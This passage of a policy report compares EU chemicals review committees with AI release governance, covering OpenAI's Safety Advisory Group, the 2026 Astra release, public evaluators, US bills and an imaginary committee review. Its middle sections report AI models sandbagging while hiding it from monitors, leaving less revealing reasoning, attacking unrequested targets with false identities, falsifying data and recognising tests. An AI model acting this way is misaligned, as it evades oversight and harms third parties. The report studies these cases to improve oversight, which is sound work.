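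The Commission never published a proposal to revise REACH. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft in September 2025, and Roswall announced on 27 April 2026 that the Commission was dropping the revision, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The chemical industry's lobby group, Cefic, had pressed for this, but some environmentalists also feared a revision. Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul* quotes Julian Schenten of the campaign group ClientEarth, who saw a significant risk that the European Parliament would dismantle REACH if the Commission reopened it.

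The Commission now plans to simplify REACH by changing only its annexes, which it can do without a new law. The annexes contain the technical requirements and the list of restrictions. Articles 69 to 73 set the order of the steps and the deadlines, so changes to the annexes can't merge the two opinions or remove a consultation. They could still make proposals easier to assess by requiring companies to supply more data.

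The separate law on ECHA could save the committees some time. Under the compromise text, they could adopt certain opinions without discussing them at a full meeting, for instance when a working group has already prepared them. This would suit routine cases and leave more time for difficult ones. But it would also let a few members decide an opinion for everyone else, so the committees would need to publish the working group's disagreements as well as its conclusions.

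REACH already has one much faster route. The Commission can restrict consumer uses of chemicals in the top two categories for causing cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm without following Articles 69 to 73, so it needs no opinion from either committee. This avoids long arguments about chemicals whose hazards are well established. This route is little help with most PFAS because the EU lacks the data to classify them.

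The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission speed up the decision on the group proposal by 2027 and streamline the procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. The Commission can meet the first target by keeping to its own three-month deadline. To meet the second, it would have to save time within the existing steps or reconsider its decision not to reopen REACH.

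## Committees inside AI companies: from model test to release decision

The EU's chemicals committees took more than three and a half years to advise on PFAS. In August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its next model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's own staff assessed the risk, a staff committee reviewed the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided to release the model.

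AI evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, so it is a form of risk assessment. Deciding whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards is a form of risk management. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) connects the two. OpenAI announced the group in December 2023, in a trial version of its safety policy. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes how the group works.

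### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

The framework covers harm that involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, at which a model makes an existing threat significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, at which it creates a new kind of threat. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

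SAG is involved from the start. It approves the company's accounts of how each capability could cause harm, and decides in unclear cases whether the framework applies to a model, which amounts to framing. Staff then run automated tests and send SAG the results in a Capabilities Report. For each test, OpenAI has already chosen a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. SAG doesn't have to follow the scores mechanically, and can conclude that the model has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for closer study, such as laboratory work or tests by outside experts.

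If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. This is the work of the evaluation stage, so the same small group does both jobs that the SAFE FOODS project wanted to give its Interface Committee.

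The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee. That person may accept it, reject it or decide without SAG, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice. The board is the last check and may reverse a decision where necessary. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports from company leadership. In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee and the full board oversight of model launches, including the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

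The chief executive or a designate also appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. The chair settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI describes the members as internal safety leaders. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company's framework did not name them. The SSC is further from management, because the board chooses its members. In 2024 Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee.

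For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked capability and its reasons for the decision. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI adds information about safeguards. It may redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Staff record SAG's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But OpenAI does not commit to publishing the recommendation, any dissent, or an explanation when leadership rejects the recommendation. The EPA's administrator, by contrast, must explain an important departure from the clean air committee's advice.

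### Four weeks in August

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did with software tools.

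The company already had another reason for caution. During an earlier hacking test, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but afterwards OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

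It is hard to tell whether these steps comply with OpenAI's own rule. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it still described the update as future work, while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. This may satisfy the rule if those controls meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI both wrote the controls and judged them sufficient.

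On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

### The evidence and the safeguards

Most of the public evidence for the decision is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. OpenAI's security experts had given Astra the source code of a web browser and an operating system, without hints about where to look for flaws. In the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack within 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's defences in 12 hours.

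OpenAI had to guard against criminals misusing the model and against the model attacking something on its own initiative. To prevent misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. In tests with disguised hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs check conversations and can block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts. OpenAI first limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to give verified security professionals wider access later.

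OpenAI's main safeguard against the second danger was training Astra to stay within its instructions. As a backup, a monitoring system checks the model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers. The system can pause or end a task that looks unauthorised, although it may act too late.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that this backup had become less reliable. Astra left less incriminating information in its notes than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading only the notes caught it less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that deliberately underperformed. This matters for SAG as well as users, because such a model could make its own Capabilities Report look reassuring.

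OpenAI still released the model because its tests showed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

### Who made the decisions

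The system card connects the committee to the final decision in one sentence, which states that the internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. For most earlier decisions, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had concluded or paused something.

| Decision about Astra | Date in 2026 | Who decided, in OpenAI's published account |
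|---|---|---|
| Critical hacking capability could not be ruled out | 6 August | Not identified |
| Which work to pause and which to continue | From 7 August | Not identified |
| Restarting the largest training run | 28 August | Not identified |
| Rating the model Critical | By 1 September | Not identified |
| Safeguards sufficient for public release | By 3 September | SAG recommended and leadership determined; no names, date or dissent |
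| Whether the board's committee should intervene | Unknown | No mention of the committee in the August and September announcements |

Under the framework, SAG should have advised on most of these questions and leadership should have decided them, which may be what happened. The lack of information about the SSC is more surprising, because OpenAI (2025) had said that overseeing major releases was part of the committee's job, and in 2024 the company reported that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. Readers would want to know at least whether the committee met before the release of the first model rated Critical.

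OpenAI's omission of the Safety Advisory Group's reasons matters more than its omission of names. Publishing individual votes might expose staff to pressure from colleagues or investors, but OpenAI could publish the group's conclusion, the conditions it attached and any minority view without identifying anyone.

### What outside testers could check

Several organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included their findings in the system card. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains on easy, medium and hard problems, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on its own experiments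 for the Critical rating. It withheld the names of the products involved because their makers were still fixing the flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. In some runs, Astra tried to insert malicious code into other people's software projects and invented false identities to win the developers' trust. It tried to attack such targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

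On 28 September AISI reported that Astra did this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows what people intend. Both claims can be true because they come from different tests. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into a forbidden system 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also often suspected that AISI's exercises were simulated, and AISI did not know how far that explained Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's leadership had to decide which tests to give more weight, and the company has not published SAG's advice on this.

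### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once shared a safety committee with Microsoft, its largest investor, which builds products on OpenAI's models. The Deployment Safety Board was meant to review new models for major risks before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo believed the tests had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval, Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (*New York Times*, June 2024).

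Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's directors had not been told about the tests, and that one director learned of them from an employee after a board meeting.

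The tests were small, and the board reportedly approved them later. But one of the two companies on a joint committee had run them without the committee's approval, and the other company's directors found out by chance. A release committee needs some practical control, such as a technical lock on the model, or at least a reliable way to learn that someone has used the model. SAG needs this too, because leadership can decide without it.

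### Other companies' rules

Other large developers also leave the final decision with senior managers, judging by their 2025 policies. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together, and the company shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, executives in charge of AI governance made the final decision after receiving a recommendation. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

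*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria include whether managers have a dedicated risk committee, whether the company has set rules for "go/no-go" decisions, and how much it reports to outsiders. Others cover internal audit, board oversight and whether a senior executive is responsible for risk.

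| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Lowest overall (Cohere) | 8% |
| Median for governance | 20% |
| Governance, if one company adopted the best practice found for each criterion | 75% |
| Having an executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Microsoft, Cohere and G42 25%; median 0% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The gap between typical and best practice was wider for governance than for any other part of the policies. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, companies could improve governance sooner than the other parts of their policies.

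The study also found that most companies left it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer because it names the chief executive or a designate. However, the study scored only companies' written promises, and mostly on whether a promise existed rather than how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company can therefore earn credit for having a risk committee even if its chief executive can ignore it.

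Some of the documents have changed since the study. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy separate from the Preparedness Framework that explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). According to the new framework, the two policies overlap and together describe the company's practices, so OpenAI's 2025 score no longer covers all its commitments. The planned revision of the Preparedness Framework will make the score more outdated.

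### Signs of capture

Everyone on SAG works for a company that earns money when it releases a model. On an FDA committee, an industry member may speak but not vote. SAG's members also depend on the chief executive for their seats as well as their jobs. Their terms last a year, so the chief executive could replace the whole group within 12 months without dismissing anyone. The overlapping terms on the US vaccine committee were supposed to prevent such quick changes. Under the framework, SAG is also supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing risk.

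The Astra case provides some evidence against capture, despite these reasons to expect it. OpenAI gave its own product its most serious rating, Critical. It also stopped part of the model's training and delayed its release. Irregular's tests alone might have supported a lower rating, so a captured committee would have had an easy excuse to choose High. But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face break-in, and a Critical rating is also a signal to customers that the model is unusually powerful.

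Researchers tested for capture on FDA advisory committees by comparing members' financial ties with their votes. That method cannot work for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because all its members have the same employer and OpenAI does not publish their votes. Outsiders could learn more from how often SAG has advised against a release and how often leadership has overruled it. OpenAI would also have to report SAG's requests for more tests or stronger safeguards, because a group that never objected might be captured or might have sent problems back early enough for staff to fix them.

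OpenAI could also influence the result by choosing the tests. For Astra, it retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and added three new ones. It set provisional thresholds for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The change made no difference to the result, because Astra also scored well below the thresholds on the old tests. At least one of the old tests was faulty, because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that each question had a single right answer. But a company under pressure could make a similar change for worse reasons, and an outside reader would have trouble telling the difference.

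The standard for safeguards is looser than the one for capabilities. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework gives examples of evidence, such as how long experts take to get past the safeguards, but sets no passing score. SAG therefore has the most discretion in judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, which decides whether the company can sell the model.

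OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are useful, but each company could truthfully point to a worse competitor, and Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

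### Whether the process is slow or rushed

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and used the time to strengthen its computer systems, test safeguards and move research to safer environments. It didn't publish the original release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was. Nothing it published suggests that waiting for SAG caused any of the delay. The framework lets SAG fast-track urgent cases and lets leadership go ahead without SAG.

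A greater worry is that the tests are too short. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Astra rarely misbehaved, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, but about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting showed signs that it was aware of being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved. AISI did not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

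The framework sets no minimum testing time for staff or outside testers. A fixed minimum would be crude, since a minor update needs less testing than a new model. SAG could instead state how long each outside tester had, which planned tests were unfinished, and why it recommended release anyway.

Delay also harms people outside OpenAI. Astra can find security flaws for those who want to fix them, so holding it back postpones repairs as well as attacks. Like the maker of a new drug, OpenAI has strong reasons to want a quick decision, but unlike the drug maker, it makes that decision itself.

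### The case for keeping the committee inside

Companies can give an internal committee access that they would hesitate to give outsiders. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's full chain of thought and the secret rules its safeguards follow, which made weaknesses easier to find. One part of their automated search for ways around the safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours on advanced AI chips. The full Safeguards Report also contains details that would help attackers, so a committee that met in public could not discuss all of it.

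Internal committees can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it, and had already begun tightening its controls. Most of the public committees in earlier cases would not yet have met. The company also employs many of the people who know most about how its models work.

The arguments from access and expertise are weaker than they look, because the company decides how much access outsiders get. Irregular found serious flaws in widely used software with Astra, and AISI found behaviour that OpenAI's main tests had not brought out. Both might have found more with longer access. Apollo could not compare Astra's chain of thought with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had never had access to the older model's. Confidentiality is a reason to vet outside experts and make them keep secrets, but not a reason to require that they be employees.

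Timing is a stronger argument for an internal committee. OpenAI made many of the important decisions about Astra before its release, including which training to stop, who inside the company could use the model and when to restart the largest run. A model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before any customer has used it. An outside committee that met only to approve the launch would have been too late to advise on those decisions, while SAG could advise on them as they came up.

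## Public oversight of AI releases: existing bodies, 2026 proposals and a worked committee design

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise on a model from its first tests to its launch, but it answers to a chief executive who may ignore its advice. Government evaluators in Britain and the United States, who are independent of the developers, also test advanced AI models, but they can't stop a release themselves. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but companies don't need its approval to launch one.

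### What public evaluators can do now

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation inside its technology department. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before a launch. The institute reports its findings to them and to ministers, and publishes some, as it did for Astra. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, require better safeguards or block a release. A developer that disliked its findings could launch anyway, or give it less time with the next model.

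The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft law that would have established CAISI by statute and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. Such a law would protect the centre's existence, but the EPA's experience suggests it would do less to protect the director's independence.

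The US government can also stop a model without CAISI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary's office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no details of the concern, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a site hostile to AI regulation. If this account is right, the order took both models off the market without Anthropic receiving an assessment it could respond to.

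It is hard to tell how voluntary American oversight is, because a company that knows officials can switch off its model may treat their requests as orders. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

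The European Union has clearer legal powers under its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can require a company to hand over information, to let the AI Office test a model, and to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the company withdraw it, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Act's duties mostly begin when a model goes on the EU market, so they largely don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

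Two groups of outsiders advise the AI Office. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the AI Office may then investigate. An advisory forum includes industry, small companies, academics and civil society groups, and gives more general advice on applying the Act. The Commission selects the members of both.

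| Body | Advise | Alert | Require changes | Block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Informally, through its reports | No | No |
| US CAISI | Yes | Informally, within government | No | No, though the Commerce Department has used other powers |
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | Yes | Receives alerts | Yes | Yes, through a Commission decision |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | Yes, formally | No | No |
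| EU advisory forum | Yes | No formal power | No | No |

The EU separated risk assessment from risk management for food after the BSE crisis, but it has not done so for AI. The AI Office tests models for the same institution that decides what to do about them. The scientific panel can prompt an inquiry but does not conclude it. The EU has officials, outside experts and stakeholders, but no regular meeting where all three consider the same model.

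### Three American bills

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the rapid change in American AI policy in 2026 to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January.

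Earlier laws mostly required companies to explain their practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported signs of a consensus that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. Three proposals from late 2026 go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, it would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, but would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally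 joined the new version.

Hashim and colleagues write that the revision contains no binding federal safety standards, while *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a federal minimum for safeguards. Both could be right if the minimum covers procedures, such as audits, and not how safe a model has to be.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would create a licensing system in which every advanced model needs approval before release. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the revised FRONTIER Act.

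The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months, but the power to order emergency halts would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three and its start date its biggest problem.

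The choice between private and government testers affects both capture and delay. A private tester that wants more work has a reason not to upset developers, unless the regulator assigns the tester and controls the fee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint that assumed private assessors, suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories. But it warned that approval before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. If CAISI were short of staff, it would have to make developers wait or let models through with little scrutiny. The EU's overdue pesticide reviews show how long such a shortage can last.

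Hashim and colleagues do not mention any body in the three proposals that would seat stakeholders alongside the evaluators and officials. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate, but on AI companies' own boards. Her plan would also require federal approval for high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework and not yet a bill.

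### Dario Amodei's plan

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive set out his own outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues instead for slowing down enough to manage the risks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles:

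- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only at launch.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
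- The agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei wants the wait to stop a model from immediately speeding up the development of the next one. That could happen while the public has no access to either model, so the wait does not apply to public release as such. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

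These waits may gain less time than they seem to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied them to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two. The result depends on the forecasters' assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but the reasoning holds for any wait that leaves the previous model available.

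In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it is strong enough. Major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that only required tests might change little. He also worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. Embedded evaluators could help, but he reports that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

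Other critics want a ban. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, responded that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei also proposes no values for the thresholds that would define a good enough test result. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain why these should be set first. They treat deployment decisions as part of risk evaluation, in which an organisation compares what it has learned about a risk with criteria it set at the planning stage, then accepts the risk or reduces it. If nobody has set the criteria, whoever decides on the release will set them after seeing the results. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways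 people could misuse their systems, so their planning is often incomplete.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a hypothetical $5 million audit would hardly matter to Anthropic but could use up a start-up's entire budget. On this view, a large company gains from the rules even if it never influences the committee that applies them.

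Amodei answers that the law should cover only frontier companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied similarly when Sacks made the same charge in October 2025. Clark said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill before the House, has thresholds that few start-ups would meet. It covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

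Safety advocates reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This conflicts with the first reply, because exempting small companies answers Sacks but leaves out some of the models these advocates worry about. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch more of them, and the government could pay for the tests when the developer is small.

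Sacks also asked why the leading companies need a law at all. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they are the frontier, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Amodei replies that self-regulation fails if even one company ignores it. Sacks also suspected that the companies wanted an approval process that would replace their liability for dangerous products. But Amodei wrote in his November essay that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

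Sacks made a more specific complaint about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. He called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A regulator could check this by requiring METR to disclose its funding and its employees' past jobs and investments, and could then bar people with close ties from particular reviews, as the FDA does. The harder problem is that there may be few qualified evaluators without ties to any large company. The FDA has similar trouble finding experts on rare diseases who have no company ties.

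Sacks's objection about delay is easier to test. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling a scheme for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences. He said that the FDA takes years to approve products, but its usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months, and companies spend much of the remaining time running trials. The wait for AI models would depend on the number of testers and on whether the regulator had to meet a deadline. Sacks's suspicion about motives could still be right, but the details that would most help large companies are visible in a bill's text: who pays, who is exempt, and whether approval reduces liability.

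### An illustrative review of one model

Everything in this example is imaginary, including the figures. A developer wants to release Heron, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The law requires a committee to review it first.

The committee has nine members. Three are managers from the national AI regulator, three are independent evaluators, and three are stakeholders: a hospital's head of computer security, a consumer advocate and a programmer who maintains free software. It is less than half the size of the Interface Committee because its members have to meet at short notice. A parliamentary committee appoints the evaluators, and stakeholder organisations choose their own representatives, so the regulator's director can't pick the whole committee. Members serve overlapping three-year terms, and the director can remove them only for misconduct.

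One manager chairs the meetings, but the managers do not vote, because the director will make the final decision and should not receive her own staff's votes as outside advice. The developer's employees answer questions and then leave. A separate team runs the tests so that the evaluators on the committee do not judge their own work.

Three weeks before testing starts, the committee agrees on the questions and on what each result would mean. It publishes both immediately, except for details that would help attackers.

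| Question | Line set before testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can Heron break into a well-defended test network without help? | One success in 20 attempts means that the stricter safeguards apply | 3 of 20 |
| Can experts get past the safeguards and obtain a working attack? | None in 200 hours of work | One after 130 hours; none in 200 hours after a repair |
| Does Heron attack systems that its instructions don't mention? | No more than 1 run in 1,000 | 2 of 2,000 |
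| Does Heron seem to recognise that it is in a test? | No more than 10% of runs | 22% |

The members disagree about what to compare Heron with. The developer suggests its previous model, which would make Heron's safeguards look good. The consumer advocate wants a comparison with not releasing Heron at all. The committee asks for both comparisons, because the second needs no extra tests. It refuses the advocate's request for a study of whether Heron helps with tax fraud, and records her objection.

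The testing team reports on day 32, and five experts spend the following week trying to get past the repaired safeguards. The committee meets on day 40. Heron has exactly met the limit on unrequested attacks, but two attacks in 2,000 runs is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 3.6 attacks per 1,000 runs, so the true rate could be more than three times the limit. Heron also recognised many of the tests, and it might behave worse when it thinks the targets are real.

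The committee should have said at the framing stage whether the limit applied to the measured rate or to the upper end of the range. The members now have to choose a standard after seeing the result, which they wanted to avoid. A larger test would only partly help, because ten attacks in 10,000 runs would still leave a range of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

Four of the six voting members recommend giving Heron only to verified security teams for the first 30 days, while the testers do 10,000 more runs. General release would follow if the measured rate stayed within the limit. One evaluator dissents and wants no release before the larger test, because verified users can also set Heron to work on real networks. The hospital's head of security also dissents, but she objects to restricting access, because most hospitals are not on the verified list and criminals can already use other models to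 look for flaws in their systems.

On day 42 the committee publishes its judgement, with the majority's reasons and both dissents. The director has until day 45 to decide. She accepts the majority's plan but adds hospitals' security teams to the first group of users. Because this departs from the advice, she has to explain it in writing, and her name is on the decision.

A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. If the committee had reported late, the director would have had to decide without its report. EU chemicals law has a similar rule, but the Commission waited for the PFAS opinions anyway. To prevent the same delay in this example, the regulator's hold on Heron expires on day 60 unless the director signs an order that gives reasons for extending it by up to 15 days.

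An automatic expiry gives the developer a reason to answer the testers slowly, so the clock stops while the developer owes them data. The regulator publishes the total number of days as well as the official count, which excludes these pauses. Otherwise it could report, as EFSA sometimes can, that it met its deadline on a review that took much longer overall.

The workload would be manageable if the committee reviewed only major new models. If five developers each released four such models a year, and each model needed two meetings, the committee would meet 40 times a year. That is still too many for volunteers, so the regulator would have to pay the members and give them staff.

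### The emergency route

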